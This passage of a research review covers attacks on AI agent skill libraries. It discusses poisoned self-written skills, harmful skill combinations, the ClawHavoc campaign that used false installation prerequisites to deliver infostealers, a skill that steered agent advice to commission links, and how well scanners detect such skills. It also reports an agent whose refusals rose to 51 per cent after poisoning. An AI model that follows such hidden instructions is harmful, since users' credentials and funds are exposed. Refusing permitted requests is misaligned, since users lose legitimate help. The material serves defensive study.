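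Repetition mattered more than the attacker's share of the records. In a smaller test with batches of 30 records, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one poisoned record, 21 with two and all 25 with three. With three poisoned records among 100, it still succeeded in 22 of 25. A system that learns from experience should ignore accidents and keep lessons that recur, and an attacker can exploit this normal behavior by repeating a false lesson.

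These rates measure only what the systems wrote. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether agents would carry out the harmful instructions. They had also turned off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. It isn't clear how much those checks would have helped, since they test whether a skill is useful, not whether its sources are trustworthy. An agent using one of the poisoned skills scored 20 per cent on ordinary spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18 per cent for an agent with no skill, so a test of usefulness wouldn't have exposed that skill.

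*SkillPoison* (2026) describes a related attack that uses records of tasks the agent completed successfully. A verifier that checks only the result approves these records, so the harmful behavior they contain also enters the library. For example, a verifier that only compares totals would pass a bank report with the right total even if the agent had also sent the export to a stranger.

None of these studies of self-written skills tested the newest models. The most recent models tested include GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only Chen and colleagues tested those. Their experiment checked the written skills for harmful instructions but didn't check for harmful actions. Mao and colleagues' results still show that the problem Shao and colleagues described in 2025 wasn't limited to that year's models.

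### What persistence adds

A skill outlasts the session in which an agent uses it, so a mistake in a skill is more serious than a mistake in a plan. Suppose an agent produces twelve bank reports a year, and a payment description in January's export contains a hostile instruction. If the agent keeps nothing from one month to the next, the instruction can affect only January's report. But if the agent writes the instruction into the skill, it can affect all twelve reports, or 120 if ten departments share the skill.

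A mistake stored in a skill can also be harder to notice than an occasional one. An agent that decided each month how to treat transfers might get them wrong in March and right in April, and the sudden change in reported spending would prompt someone to check. A skill with the wrong rule makes the same error in every month's totals, so comparing reports doesn't reveal it.

Mao and colleagues used two of their 21 combinations to measure how quickly harm increases. After one block of three malicious tasks, the rate of harm in the new session rose from 16.0 to 35.3 per cent. Two more blocks raised it only to 41.3 per cent. When the malicious tasks came early in the sequence, leaving more tasks in which an unsafe skill could do damage, agents did harm in 40.7 per cent of the harmless tasks in the learning period, compared with 19.8 per cent when the malicious tasks came late.

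The starting rate of 16 per cent is surprisingly high for agents that had met no malicious tasks. The control average across all 21 combinations was 1.5 per cent, and these two combinations alone could account for that (2 × 16 / 21 ≈ 1.5). If so, harmless experience was safe for most combinations but not all.

Later good experience didn't reliably remove the harm. When the system learned from malicious and harmless tasks in the same batch, the rates stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the rates for separate batches. The unsafe step was usually part of an otherwise useful skill, so the system kept improving the skill without removing the step.

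A harmful step can also spread when a system builds new skills from old ones. If the system merges a poisoned bank-report skill with a clean one for card statements, the new skill may include the harmful step, and deleting the original won't remove it from the new one. Chen and colleagues describe another risk in shared libraries, though they didn't test it. Agents that follow a poisoned skill repeat the harmful step throughout their records, and a system that learns from those records can treat the repetitions as independent evidence that the step is good practice.

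*EvoSkill Injection* (2026) measured how agents behaved after malicious skills had entered their libraries. The share of harmful responses rose from 6.5 to 19.2 per cent for AutoSkill and from 8.8 to 15.2 per cent for ExpeL, and it reached 32.5 per cent for Voyager. ExpeL also became much less useful. Its refusal rate rose from 16.2 to 51.0 per cent, and it refused many requests that it could previously answer.

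### Skills that become unsafe later

A skill can become dangerous without any change to its files. Suppose the bank-report skill tells the agent to fetch the current report template from a web address. Someone checks the skill in March, finds the right template there and approves it. In June the owner of the address lets the registration lapse, and a stranger registers it. The agent now fetches whatever the stranger puts there, though the skill's files are the same as when they were approved. Anthropic advises users who audit a skill to pay particular attention to instructions that connect to outside sources and to software the skill depends on.

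Badhe and Tiwari list several ways an update can make a trusted skill unsafe. A new version may ask for more permissions, replace a harmless tool with a more powerful one, or bring in compromised third-party software. An attacker may also take over the publisher's account. Returning to an earlier version can also be dangerous, because an old release with a known fault may still carry a valid signature. They think updates matter more for skills than for many other kinds of software, because agents may start using a new version before anyone has looked at it.

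A skill can become unsafe without anyone attacking it. Li notes that skill libraries go out of date as tasks, tools, models and safety requirements change. For example, the bank-report skill might send each transaction to an outside service to be categorized. This may be acceptable while the bank's export contains only amounts and suppliers' names. If the bank later adds employees' names and account numbers, the same step will start to disclose personal data, even though the report looks the same.

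### Harm from combining harmless skills

Two skills can each pass a careful review and still do harm together. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) describe three ways this can happen and test them in simulated environments where they could record what the agents changed.

- **Capability flow.** One skill finds something, and another acts on it. A skill that lists files containing customer data is harmless if it only reads them, and so is a skill that uploads the files it is given. An agent that passes the first skill's list to the second publishes the customer data.
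- **Trust transfer.** One skill produces a favourable assessment, and the agent takes it as a reason to do something risky. For example, a security skill reports that a package has passed its checks, and the agent then installs it without looking any further.
- **Authorisation confusion.** The agent mistakes advice for permission. A compliance skill might note that a request "appears documented", and the agent treats the note as approval.

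Xie and colleagues express the risk of a particular sequence of skills as

r = a × q,

where a is the probability that the agent uses the skills in that sequence and q is the probability that harm follows if it does. If an agent connects the file-listing and upload skills in 40 per cent of tasks, and customer data gets out in half of those, r = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Checking each skill separately estimates neither number. A favourable security report can raise both, because it makes the agent more likely to continue to the risky step and less likely to examine it.

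The tests used five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With capability flow, combined skills led to harm in up to 33.6 per cent of trials, while the rate for single skills was close to zero. With trust transfer, the rate was above 96.5 per cent on four of the five models. With authorisation confusion, the share of risky requests that agents approved rose from 15.7 to 27.0 per cent. The researchers designed these scenarios to produce the problem, so the tests show that it can occur, but the rates do not measure how often it does in ordinary use.

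*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about attributing harm to capability flow. It considers a rule that forbids any skill from both reading files and sending data over the network. A skill that only reads files passes, as does one that only sends data, but an agent with both installed has the forbidden combination. In a control experiment, however, agents complied with the risky requests most often when they had no skills installed, in 17 of 18 cases. Harm therefore depended mainly on whether the model would comply, not on the pair of skills. This makes sense for coding agents, which can often read files and use the network without any skill. Trust transfer and authorisation confusion are harder to dismiss in this way, because in both a skill gives the agent a reason to act that it wouldn't otherwise have.

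Checking combinations of skills in advance would be a large job. A library of 200 skills needs 200 individual reviews, but it contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, not counting groups of three or the order in which the agent uses the skills. Most pairs will never occur in the same task, but a reviewer who sees only the skills doesn't know which ones will, because that depends on what the user asks for.

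## What have audits and attacks on public skill registries shown?

OpenClaw is an open-source AI personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Users instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can run commands, change files and use the accounts they connect to it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, Peter Steinberger launched it in 2025 as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic asked for a name change, and renamed it OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It quickly became popular, and its users installed skills from a public registry called ClawHub.

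The Hacker News reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on the registry. Nobody reviewed the skills before they appeared, so an attacker could offer a harmful one for free to people whose agents had access to their email, passwords and cryptocurrency.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first wave of malicious skills appeared between 27 and 29 January 2026. Paul McCarty counted 28 of them in *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), a report for OpenSourceMalware, a community site that tracks malicious software packages. Most posed as cryptocurrency trading tools. Their documentation was 500 to 700 lines long and described the trading functions in convincing detail. It also contained repeated warnings that the skill wouldn't work until the user installed a separate authentication program, which was malware.

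A larger wave followed from 31 January to 2 February. One account, hightower6eu, published most of it, often uploading the same skill many times under slightly different names. McCarty lists 28 copies of a single "auto-updater".

The security software company Koi (2026) named the campaign ClawHavoc and grouped its skills by how they were disguised. The largest group, 111 skills, posed as cryptocurrency tools. Others posed as tools for summarising or downloading YouTube videos (57), following finance and social media (51), trading on the prediction market Polymarket (34) or connecting to Google Workspace (17). Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it.

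Nearly all of these skills used a false installation requirement. The fake Yahoo Finance skill, for example, had a professional-looking page that listed a helper program as a prerequisite and explained how to get it on Windows or a Mac. If the user or the agent followed the steps, the computer downloaded and ran an infostealer, malware that collects passwords and other secrets. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), no antivirus engine flagged the skill itself, because it contained almost no code and only directed people to a harmful program stored elsewhere.

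Koi and VirusTotal identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, documents, server login keys, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. McCarty's team examined a different file from the same campaign and thought it was a new strain of another infostealer, NovaStealer.

Koi's first audit also found six malicious skills that Koi didn't count as part of ClawHavoc. One posed as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw stores its credentials, and sent the contents to an outside address. Two were functional Polymarket search tools that gave the attacker control of the computer when the user ran an ordinary search. The other three used a fake authentication program.

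Most of these attacks would have worked without an AI agent. *MalSkillBench* examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found a false prerequisite in 607 of them (86.3 per cent). The paper classes most of the sample as familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting. ClawHavoc is therefore strong evidence that attackers will use an open registry, but it provides little evidence of how often agents obey hidden instructions outside the laboratory.

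### Discovery and response

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, used his own OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time, then checked its findings himself. The malicious skills were easy to find. McCarty's team found its first within minutes, and many of the skills had their harmful instructions in the opening paragraph of SKILL.md.

McCarty contacted ClawHub's administrators and Steinberger several times to get the skills removed, and Steinberger eventually replied that he had too much to do to deal with the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine. When McCarty last updated his report, on 3 February, most of the skills were still in ClawHub's public GitHub repository.

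Steinberger then added a way for users to report skills, and ClawHub hid any skill that more than three people had reported. He also appointed Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who had published several criticisms of OpenClaw, as the project's security representative, and accepted the help VirusTotal had offered in its report of 2 February. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub began to scan every new skill with VirusTotal's tools, approve those that seemed harmless, label suspicious ones, block malicious ones and rescan everything daily.

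### Why the counts differ

TechRadar's *Moltbot is now OpenClaw* cited early reports of at least 14 malicious skills. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gave a count of more than 230 up to 1 February. Koi reported 341 and attributed 335 of them to ClawHavoc, while OpenSourceMalware reported 386.

These figures differ partly because the attackers were still uploading. VirusTotal had identified 314 malicious skills from hightower6eu by 2 February, and McCarty's final version lists 354 from the same account.

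Koi treated the three skills with a fake authentication program as a separate campaign, while McCarty included them because they used the same server as the rest. McCarty gives 386 both as the total and as the size of the second wave. It is probably the total, because his breakdown by account adds up to 386 and includes accounts from the first wave. That total appears to include at least one skill that he marks as not malicious in his list.

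The highest count of malicious skills on ClawHub is 1,184. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes it to Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, which had linked that many packages to 12 accounts by 5 February. One account had uploaded 677 of them. Koi's updated count on 16 February was only 824, in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so timing doesn't explain Antiy's higher figure. Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had already deleted, or counted several versions of one skill separately. Because the 1,184 figure is second-hand and its method is unclear, the evidence supports "more than 800" better than "nearly 1,200". The counts overlap heavily, so adding them together would count many skills more than once.

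### The skill with inflated downloads

One of the best-known malicious skills, "What Would Elon Do?", was a researcher's demonstration, although Jiang and colleagues' account of ClawHavoc implies that it was part of that campaign. The skill reached the top of the registry's download ranking. O'Reilly told 404 Media that he had made it as an experiment, and told The Stack that he had pushed its download count above 4,000 by exploiting the registry's failure to check for repeated downloads by the same person. By his account, 16 developers in seven countries ran the skill within eight hours, and it only contacted his server.

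Coinlive reported that the security firm GoPlus described the same skill as a trojan that stole keys and caused financial losses. Coinlive took this from another news site, and the claim contradicts the account of the man who wrote the skill. Without confirmation, it isn't good evidence that anyone lost money.

In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL showed that a skill for making GIF images could download and run ransomware (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Skills in the Wild*). *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a later paper with the same first author (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lists ransomware delivered through skills among real-world incidents, but it cites the same demonstration.

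### What downloads say about victims

McCarty reported almost 7,000 downloads of hightower6eu's 354 skills, an average of about 20 each, and said that some were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. The download count doesn't measure how many people had their passwords stolen.

The download counter was unreliable. O'Reilly's skill showed more than 4,000 downloads when he had seen 16 developers run it. The security company Silverfort also found a way to raise a skill's count without limit and without logging in, according to VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*. In Silverfort's test, the inflated count made both people and agents more likely to choose the skill.

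Even genuine downloads include some by security teams, who were in no danger because they downloaded the skills to study them. If five teams had each downloaded all 354 skills once, and ClawHub had counted every download, they would account for 1,770 downloads, a quarter of the total. One user might also have tried several copies of the same skill. In most cases, downloading a skill did no harm by itself, because the user or agent still had to install the false prerequisite.

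A download count can also understate the number of victims. Copies of the skills were available on GitHub, where ClawHub didn't count downloads, and one infected work computer may hold credentials for a whole company's systems.

Koi, VirusTotal and OpenSourceMalware describe what the malware could steal, but they don't identify any victims or report an amount stolen. Someone probably did lose something, given how many of these skills were available and how openly they targeted cryptocurrency. But a person whose wallet is emptied may never connect the theft with a skill, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nothing was stolen.

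### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious skills

ClawHavoc prompted alarming statistics about skills in general, but many of them count vulnerable or suspicious skills rather than malicious ones. A **vulnerable** skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, such as an access key that its author left in a script. A **suspicious** skill shows signs that call for a closer look. For example, a bank-report skill that reads a password and contacts an outside address may be stealing the password or just logging in to the bank. A skill is **malicious** if there is good evidence that its author meant it to do harm.

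The most widely quoted figure comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of 31,132 skills. They collected 42,447 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025 and removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills, and 7,353 whose repositories no longer existed. A rule-based scanner and a set of language-model tools looked for 14 patterns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the skills that either had flagged.

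The researchers define "vulnerability" broadly enough to include deliberate attacks, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous even if nobody intended harm. For example, they count a skill's failure to specify the exact version of a software library it depends on, because the skill could then load a compromised update. This was the most common pattern in a separate sample of 1,218 skills.

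To check their method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, with a third helping to resolve disagreements, and identified 63 as vulnerable. The automated system found 52 of these, missed 11 and wrongly flagged another 8. Because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, its total of 60 was close to the true number. Repeated runs and reworded prompts gave somewhat different results, and the researchers put the true share of vulnerable skills between 23 and 30 per cent. Leaving out security tools, which often look dangerous because of what they are for, lowers the estimate to 24.8 per cent.

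The paper's weakest claim is that 5.2 per cent of skills had severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". The researchers assigned a severity to each pattern in advance and did not investigate what each skill's author intended. One severe pattern is downloading and running a script, which many legitimate installers also do.

### Testing what skills do

Liu, Chen and colleagues wanted to distinguish malicious skills from ones with accidental flaws. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries and narrowed them down in three stages.

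1. They searched scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns, with GPT-5.2 reading the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4 per cent.
2. They ran each candidate several times in a sandbox that contained fake passwords and keys, and recorded its file use and network traffic. Of the candidates, 762 did something that called for review, such as sending a fake key to an outside address.
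3. Two researchers independently examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's security.

The 157 malicious skills were 0.16 per cent of all the skills, compared with the 5.2 per cent that the earlier paper had described as probably malicious. Only one candidate in 27 was malicious, so counting every suspicious skill as malicious would greatly overstate the number. The registries removed them all after the researchers reported them.

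The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They also rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9 per cent were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would include about 78 more malicious skills, for a total of 235, or 0.24 per cent of all the skills in the study. Of the 413, 93.2 per cent contained triggers that hadn't fired within the 60 seconds allowed for each test. The code behind those triggers may have been harmless, but if much of it was harmful, the true number would be far higher.

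Among the confirmed cases, 110 skills downloaded and ran outside code, mostly to steal data, without trying to override the agent's instructions. Only 16 tried to take control of the agent through its instructions without running outside code, and 8 did both. Even so, 84.2 per cent of the harmful elements were in SKILL.md, since an instruction to download a program is also text. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found similar aims in 82 malicious skills that hid their purpose behind a harmless one. The two main types were skills that installed malware (34 of them) and skills that stole credentials. In a rarer case, a skill sent an agent's financial queries through a server the attacker controlled, which exposed the user's requests and possibly their login sessions.

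### Snyk's audit

Snyk (2026) examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh as of 5 February. It found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them (36.8 per cent) and at least one critical issue in 534 (13.4 per cent). Human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. Snyk sells security software and used the audit to promote its skill scanner.

Snyk's headline mixes up these categories. Its figure of 1,467 "malicious payloads" is the number of skills with any flaw. It also puts prompt injection in 36 per cent of skills, although Snyk's own table gives 2.6 per cent on ClawHub. The most common flaw there, in 17.7 per cent of skills, was fetching material from outside sources, which can expose an agent to prompt injection but is also necessary for a skill that reads the news. Snyk's researchers summarise the results more carefully in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner,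 Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), where they report the 76 malicious skills and the 13.4 per cent with critical issues.

Snyk also found that 91 per cent of the confirmed malicious skills used prompt injection. It counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, including, in its sample scan, a false prerequisite with a disguised installation command. This definition largely explains why the finding seems to conflict with the view of ClawHavoc as ordinary malware distribution.

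Snyk detected secrets written directly into 10.9 per cent of ClawHub skills. Some were access keys that authors had forgotten to remove, but others were part of an attack, such as the password to an archive containing malware. The figure therefore does not measure how many authors leaked a working key.

### Comparing the audits

*ClawdPwned* examined 2,556 OpenClaw skills and judged 49 "likely malicious". *MalSkills* (2026) covered 150,108 skills on seven registries. An automated system flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 of those as malicious.

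| Audit | Skills examined | Vulnerable or suspicious (%) | Malicious | Malicious (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | – | 341 | 11.9 |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 36.8 | 76 | 1.9 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | – | 49 (likely) | 1.9 |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1 | – | – |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4 | 157 | 0.16 |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 0.4 | 400 | 0.27 |

Koi found a share of malicious skills more than 70 times as high as Liu, Chen and colleagues did. Most of this gap is due to one campaign, ClawHavoc. Without its 335 skills, Koi's audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24 per cent, which is close to the results for the larger collections. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an estimate higher than Koi's, in which Bitdefender estimated that about 17 per cent of the OpenClaw skills it analysed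 were malicious.

Much of the material in those collections also comes from a few busy attackers. One attacker, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, published 54.1 per cent of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. Without that attacker, the share of skills confirmed as malicious would fall from 0.16 to about 0.07 per cent. An attacker who uploads 300 copies of a skill raises the percentage far more than ten attackers who upload one each, though the ten may be harder to stop.

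These percentages don't measure the chance that a newly installed skill is malicious, because people don't install skills at random. A small share of the skills on skills.sh accounts for nearly all installations there, and Snyk found no critical issues in the registry's top 100. Snyk nevertheless tells readers that a skill they installed in the past month has a 13 per cent chance of containing a critical flaw. ClawHub's users may have been at greater risk, since some of the most downloaded skills there were malicious.

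*MalSkills* also shows that all seven registries had malicious skills, not just ClawHub. The researchers found 262 previously unreported ones on ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, all of which claimed to run security checks.

### Incidents after the first campaign

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, after scanning had begun, and found five harmful skills that users could still download. Two of them, published by one account on 17 May, posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for following financial markets. Both used a false prerequisite to install a Mac infostealer, as ClawHavoc had. The malware and the server were new, but a server from the February campaign was also still active more than three months after researchers exposed it. In June, the news article *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on the infostealers.

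A third skill delivered the same malware as the February campaign. The security company JFrog had described it publicly in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

The other two skills made money through the agent's normal work. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without editing the skill. The recommendations would have looked like the agent's own judgement, with no stolen password or infected file to reveal the problem.

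The last skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token. The operator could buy the token first at the lowest price, then sell once the agents' activity had attracted outside buyers. Unit 42 calls this fraud but doesn't say how much anyone lost. These two cases are more specific to agents than ClawHavoc because they depend on an agent giving advice or spending money on someone's behalf.

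ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported the skills. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, has a commercial interest in these findings because it recommends its own products against such attacks. One of those products is Koi's, so the two companies' reports aren't commercially independent of each other.

Skills with misleading official-looking names were also reported in June. Manifold Security found 23 whose names began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/" although neither project had published them, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a news brief that its publisher labels as machine-generated. Underhill (2026) calls this practice "scope squatting" in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. According to the brief, the 23 were among 1,508 skills on ClawHub. Those must have been only part of the registry, since Koi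 had counted more than 10,700 skills in February.

Manifold found no evidence of malicious code in these skills, but a later update could have added some, so they belong in the suspicious category. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June, removed all 23 skills by 19 June and set up a way for brand owners to claim their names.

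## How well do scanning, permissions and human review work?

The registry may scan a skill for malicious content, a person may read it before installing it, and the harness may limit what the agent can do with it. Scanners that use a language model catch most malicious skills in tests, but they also flag many harmless ones. Permissions and isolation can contain a skill that scanners miss, though there is less evidence on how well they do this and how much ordinary work they obstruct.

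### Checks at publication

Checks on the publisher are usually weak. According to *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), the registries ClawHub and SkillsDirectory required a GitHub account to submit a skill in March 2026. A third registry, Skills.sh, required no login and listed a skill once someone had installed it with the registry's command-line tool. A login gives the registry an account to ban, but it doesn't establish who the author is or what the skill does.

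Registries therefore depend mainly on scanning. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists the scanners that five registries use.

| Registry | Scanners |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | Its own rules, NVIDIA's skillspector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard |
| skillmd.com | Its own rules, Cisco's skill-scanner, NVIDIA's skillspector |
| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket |
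| SkillsMP | None |
| skills.rest | None |

SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files, so the lack of a scanner there affects a large share of public skills.

ClawHub's first scans, introduced after ClawHavoc, used VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines. VirusTotal compared each skill's digital fingerprint with those of known malware and used a language model to analyse the skill's behaviour. OpenClaw itself said the scans were "not a silver bullet". Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillProbe* that the scans couldn't confirm that a skill's description matched what its code did. The scans also examined each skill separately, so they couldn't find harm that arises from combining skills. VirusTotal isn't in Yang and colleagues' list for ClawHub, so the registry may have replaced it.

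Badhe and Tiwari tested publication checks on six kinds of malicious skill. Fixed rules, covering such things as signatures, version numbers and dangerous code patterns, let in 52.9 per cent of the malicious skills. A language model that compared each skill's instructions with its description and permissions let in 42.9 per cent. Only 7.9 per cent got past both. If the two checks had missed attacks independently, 23 per cent would have got through (0.529 × 0.429), so each caught much of what the other missed. This is partly due to the test's design, since three kinds of attack broke a structural rule, such as having no valid signature, and the other three were deceptive in meaning. The combined check also rejected 20 per cent of harmless skills, while the rules alone rejected none.

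### Scanning methods

A **signature** scanner compares a skill's files with records of known malware. If the bank-report skill sent a copy of the bank export to a stranger, the scanner would detect the harmful step only if someone had already reported the same file or a recognisable part of it. In *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal caught 21.6 per cent of 3,944 malicious skills, most of which the researchers had generated for the test. Its detection rate was up to 66 percentage points higher on malicious skills from real registries, but most of those skills came from a few large campaigns.

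VirusTotal wrongly flagged only 4 of the benchmark's 4,000 harmless skills, but those skills had already passed ClawHub's screening. Holzbauer and colleagues, who did not select skills this way, found that 36.2 per cent of the ClawHub skills with a VirusTotal result had failed. Signatures can also be loose patterns instead of exact matches. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a pattern-matching tool called YARA caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 49 of 60 harmless ones.

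**Code analysis** looks for risky operations and can trace data through a script. It could detect that the bank-report script reads the export and sends its contents in a network request. It might also flag the script if the request went to the bank, and it could miss the harmful step if the author had written it as a sentence in SKILL.md. In one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, where the attacks were mostly in plain language, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5 per cent of malicious skills using rules alone and 96.8 per cent with a language model added.

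A **language model** can read the code and instructions together and judge whether a report-writing skill should send the export anywhere. But an attacker may have written the text it reads, and Guo and colleagues warn that the auditing system can itself become a target.

Another method is to run the skill and observe what it does. *SkillSentry* (2026) does this in a simulated environment and caught 96.12 per cent of harmful skills on one benchmark. Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, caught 97.03 per cent but also flagged 53.68 per cent of harmless skills, whereas SkillSentry rarely rejected harmless ones. Running a skill reveals only what it does during the test, so a harmful step that waits for a particular date or file may not appear.

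### How often scanners are wrong

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. The table gives some of the results.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught (%) | Harmless skills flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | Rules | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| skill-scanner | Rules and code analysis | 36.1 | 12.0 |
| skillspector | Rules | 52.0 | 17.3 |
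| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1 | 50.4 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent with GPT-5.4 | 86.1 | 8.5 |
| skillspector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2 | 22.2 |
| skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1 | 17.8 |
| skill-vetter | Agent with Qwen3.6 | 93.0 | 6.3 |

Skill-vetter, which none of the registries uses, had the best overall result. It is itself a skill, with instructions for a coding agent to inspect another skill's files and judge whether that skill's permissions fit its purpose.

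A more expensive model didn't always help. Yang and colleagues found that skill-vetter caught only slightly more malicious skills with GPT-5.4 than with Qwen3.6, a smaller model they ran on their own computers, but flagged 30.8 per cent of harmless skills instead of 6.3 per cent.

Results also vary greatly between studies. Cisco's scanner, when used with a language model, flagged 17.8 per cent of harmless skills in the table above, 36.6 per cent in MalSkillBench, 53.7 per cent in SkillSentry's comparison and 66.7 per cent in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. The studies used different harmless skills and didn't all count flags the same way. Yang and colleagues counted only findings rated high or critical, whereas *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted every skill that the scanner didn't mark as safe.

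The same scanner without a language model caught between 2.5 and 8.2 per cent of malicious skills in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), compared with 36.1 per cent in the table. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which introduces the SkillTrustBench benchmark, reports scores above 0.98 out of 1 for AI-Infra-Guard with the strongest models. On a similar score that combines misses and false alarms, Yang and colleagues measured no more than 0.898 across their seven datasets. A scanner's error rate in one study is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a particular registry.

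Yang and colleagues also investigated the scanners' mistakes. Access to passwords, settings or other local data accounted for 36 per cent of the findings behind false alarms. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued the key, which is how the skill logs in. In about three quarters of the attacks missed by scanners with a language model, the scanner found harmful content but dismissed it or rated it too low to block the skill. Better instructions may therefore help. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions, its average score rose in eight of nine tests.

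Cost isn't a serious obstacle to scanning. Scanning a skill with a language model cost between $0.0004 and $0.55, depending on the scanner and the model. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter cost about a tenth of a cent per skill, so using it to scan four million skills once would cost about $4,600.

### What a flag means

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. For example, if a registry had 10,000 skills, of which 1 per cent were malicious, and its scanner caught 95 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, it would flag 95 malicious skills and 495 harmless ones.

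- Of the 100 malicious skills, the scanner flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 harmless skills, it flags 495.

It flags 590 skills in total, and 95 / 590, or about 16 per cent, are malicious. In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of those that the scanner catches, and f the share of harmless skills that it flags, the share of flagged skills that are malicious is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

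If only 0.24 per cent of skills were malicious, which is closer to what the larger audits found, the result would be about 4 per cent.

A pass is more informative. In the example, 5 of the 9,410 skills that the scanner didn't flag are malicious, or about one in 1,900, compared with one in 100 before the scan. This estimate is optimistic because attackers can revise a skill until it passes a public scanner, which may make malicious skills in a registry harder to catch than those in a test.

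ClawHub's warnings are much more frequent than the example assumes. Yang and colleagues collected skillspector's results for 84,560 skills there, and 45.8 per cent carried a recommendation not to install. Even if 5 per cent of the skills were malicious and all of them got this warning, about nine in ten warnings would be false. Users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills have little reason to take them seriously.

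### Disagreement between scanners, and what context adds

Scanners seldom agree, so acting only when several flag the same skill would reduce false alarms but ignore most flagged skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but only one scanner flagged 6,032 of these, and all five flagged just 33. Across ClawHub and skills.sh, individual scanners flagged between 3.8 and 41.9 per cent of skills.

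Some of these flags disappear when the scanner examines more than the skill's own folder. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks suspicious by itself, but not if it belongs to an established project for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues took a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3-based analyser had flagged as serious risks. They gave a language model extracts from the GitHub project surrounding each skill and had it judge whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious.

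Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 (0.52 per cent) remained suspicious after the check, which cost about one cent per skill. Most flags in this sample were therefore probably false alarms, but the 0.52 per cent figure is uncertain. The model saw only a project's documentation and at most three other files, and an attacker can build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The sample also left out ClawHub, where attackers had published hundreds of malicious skills, because its skills had no surrounding GitHub project to examine.

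Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them harmless. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 15 per cent of the flagged projects were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain none about one time in twenty (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05).

### Auditing with several agents

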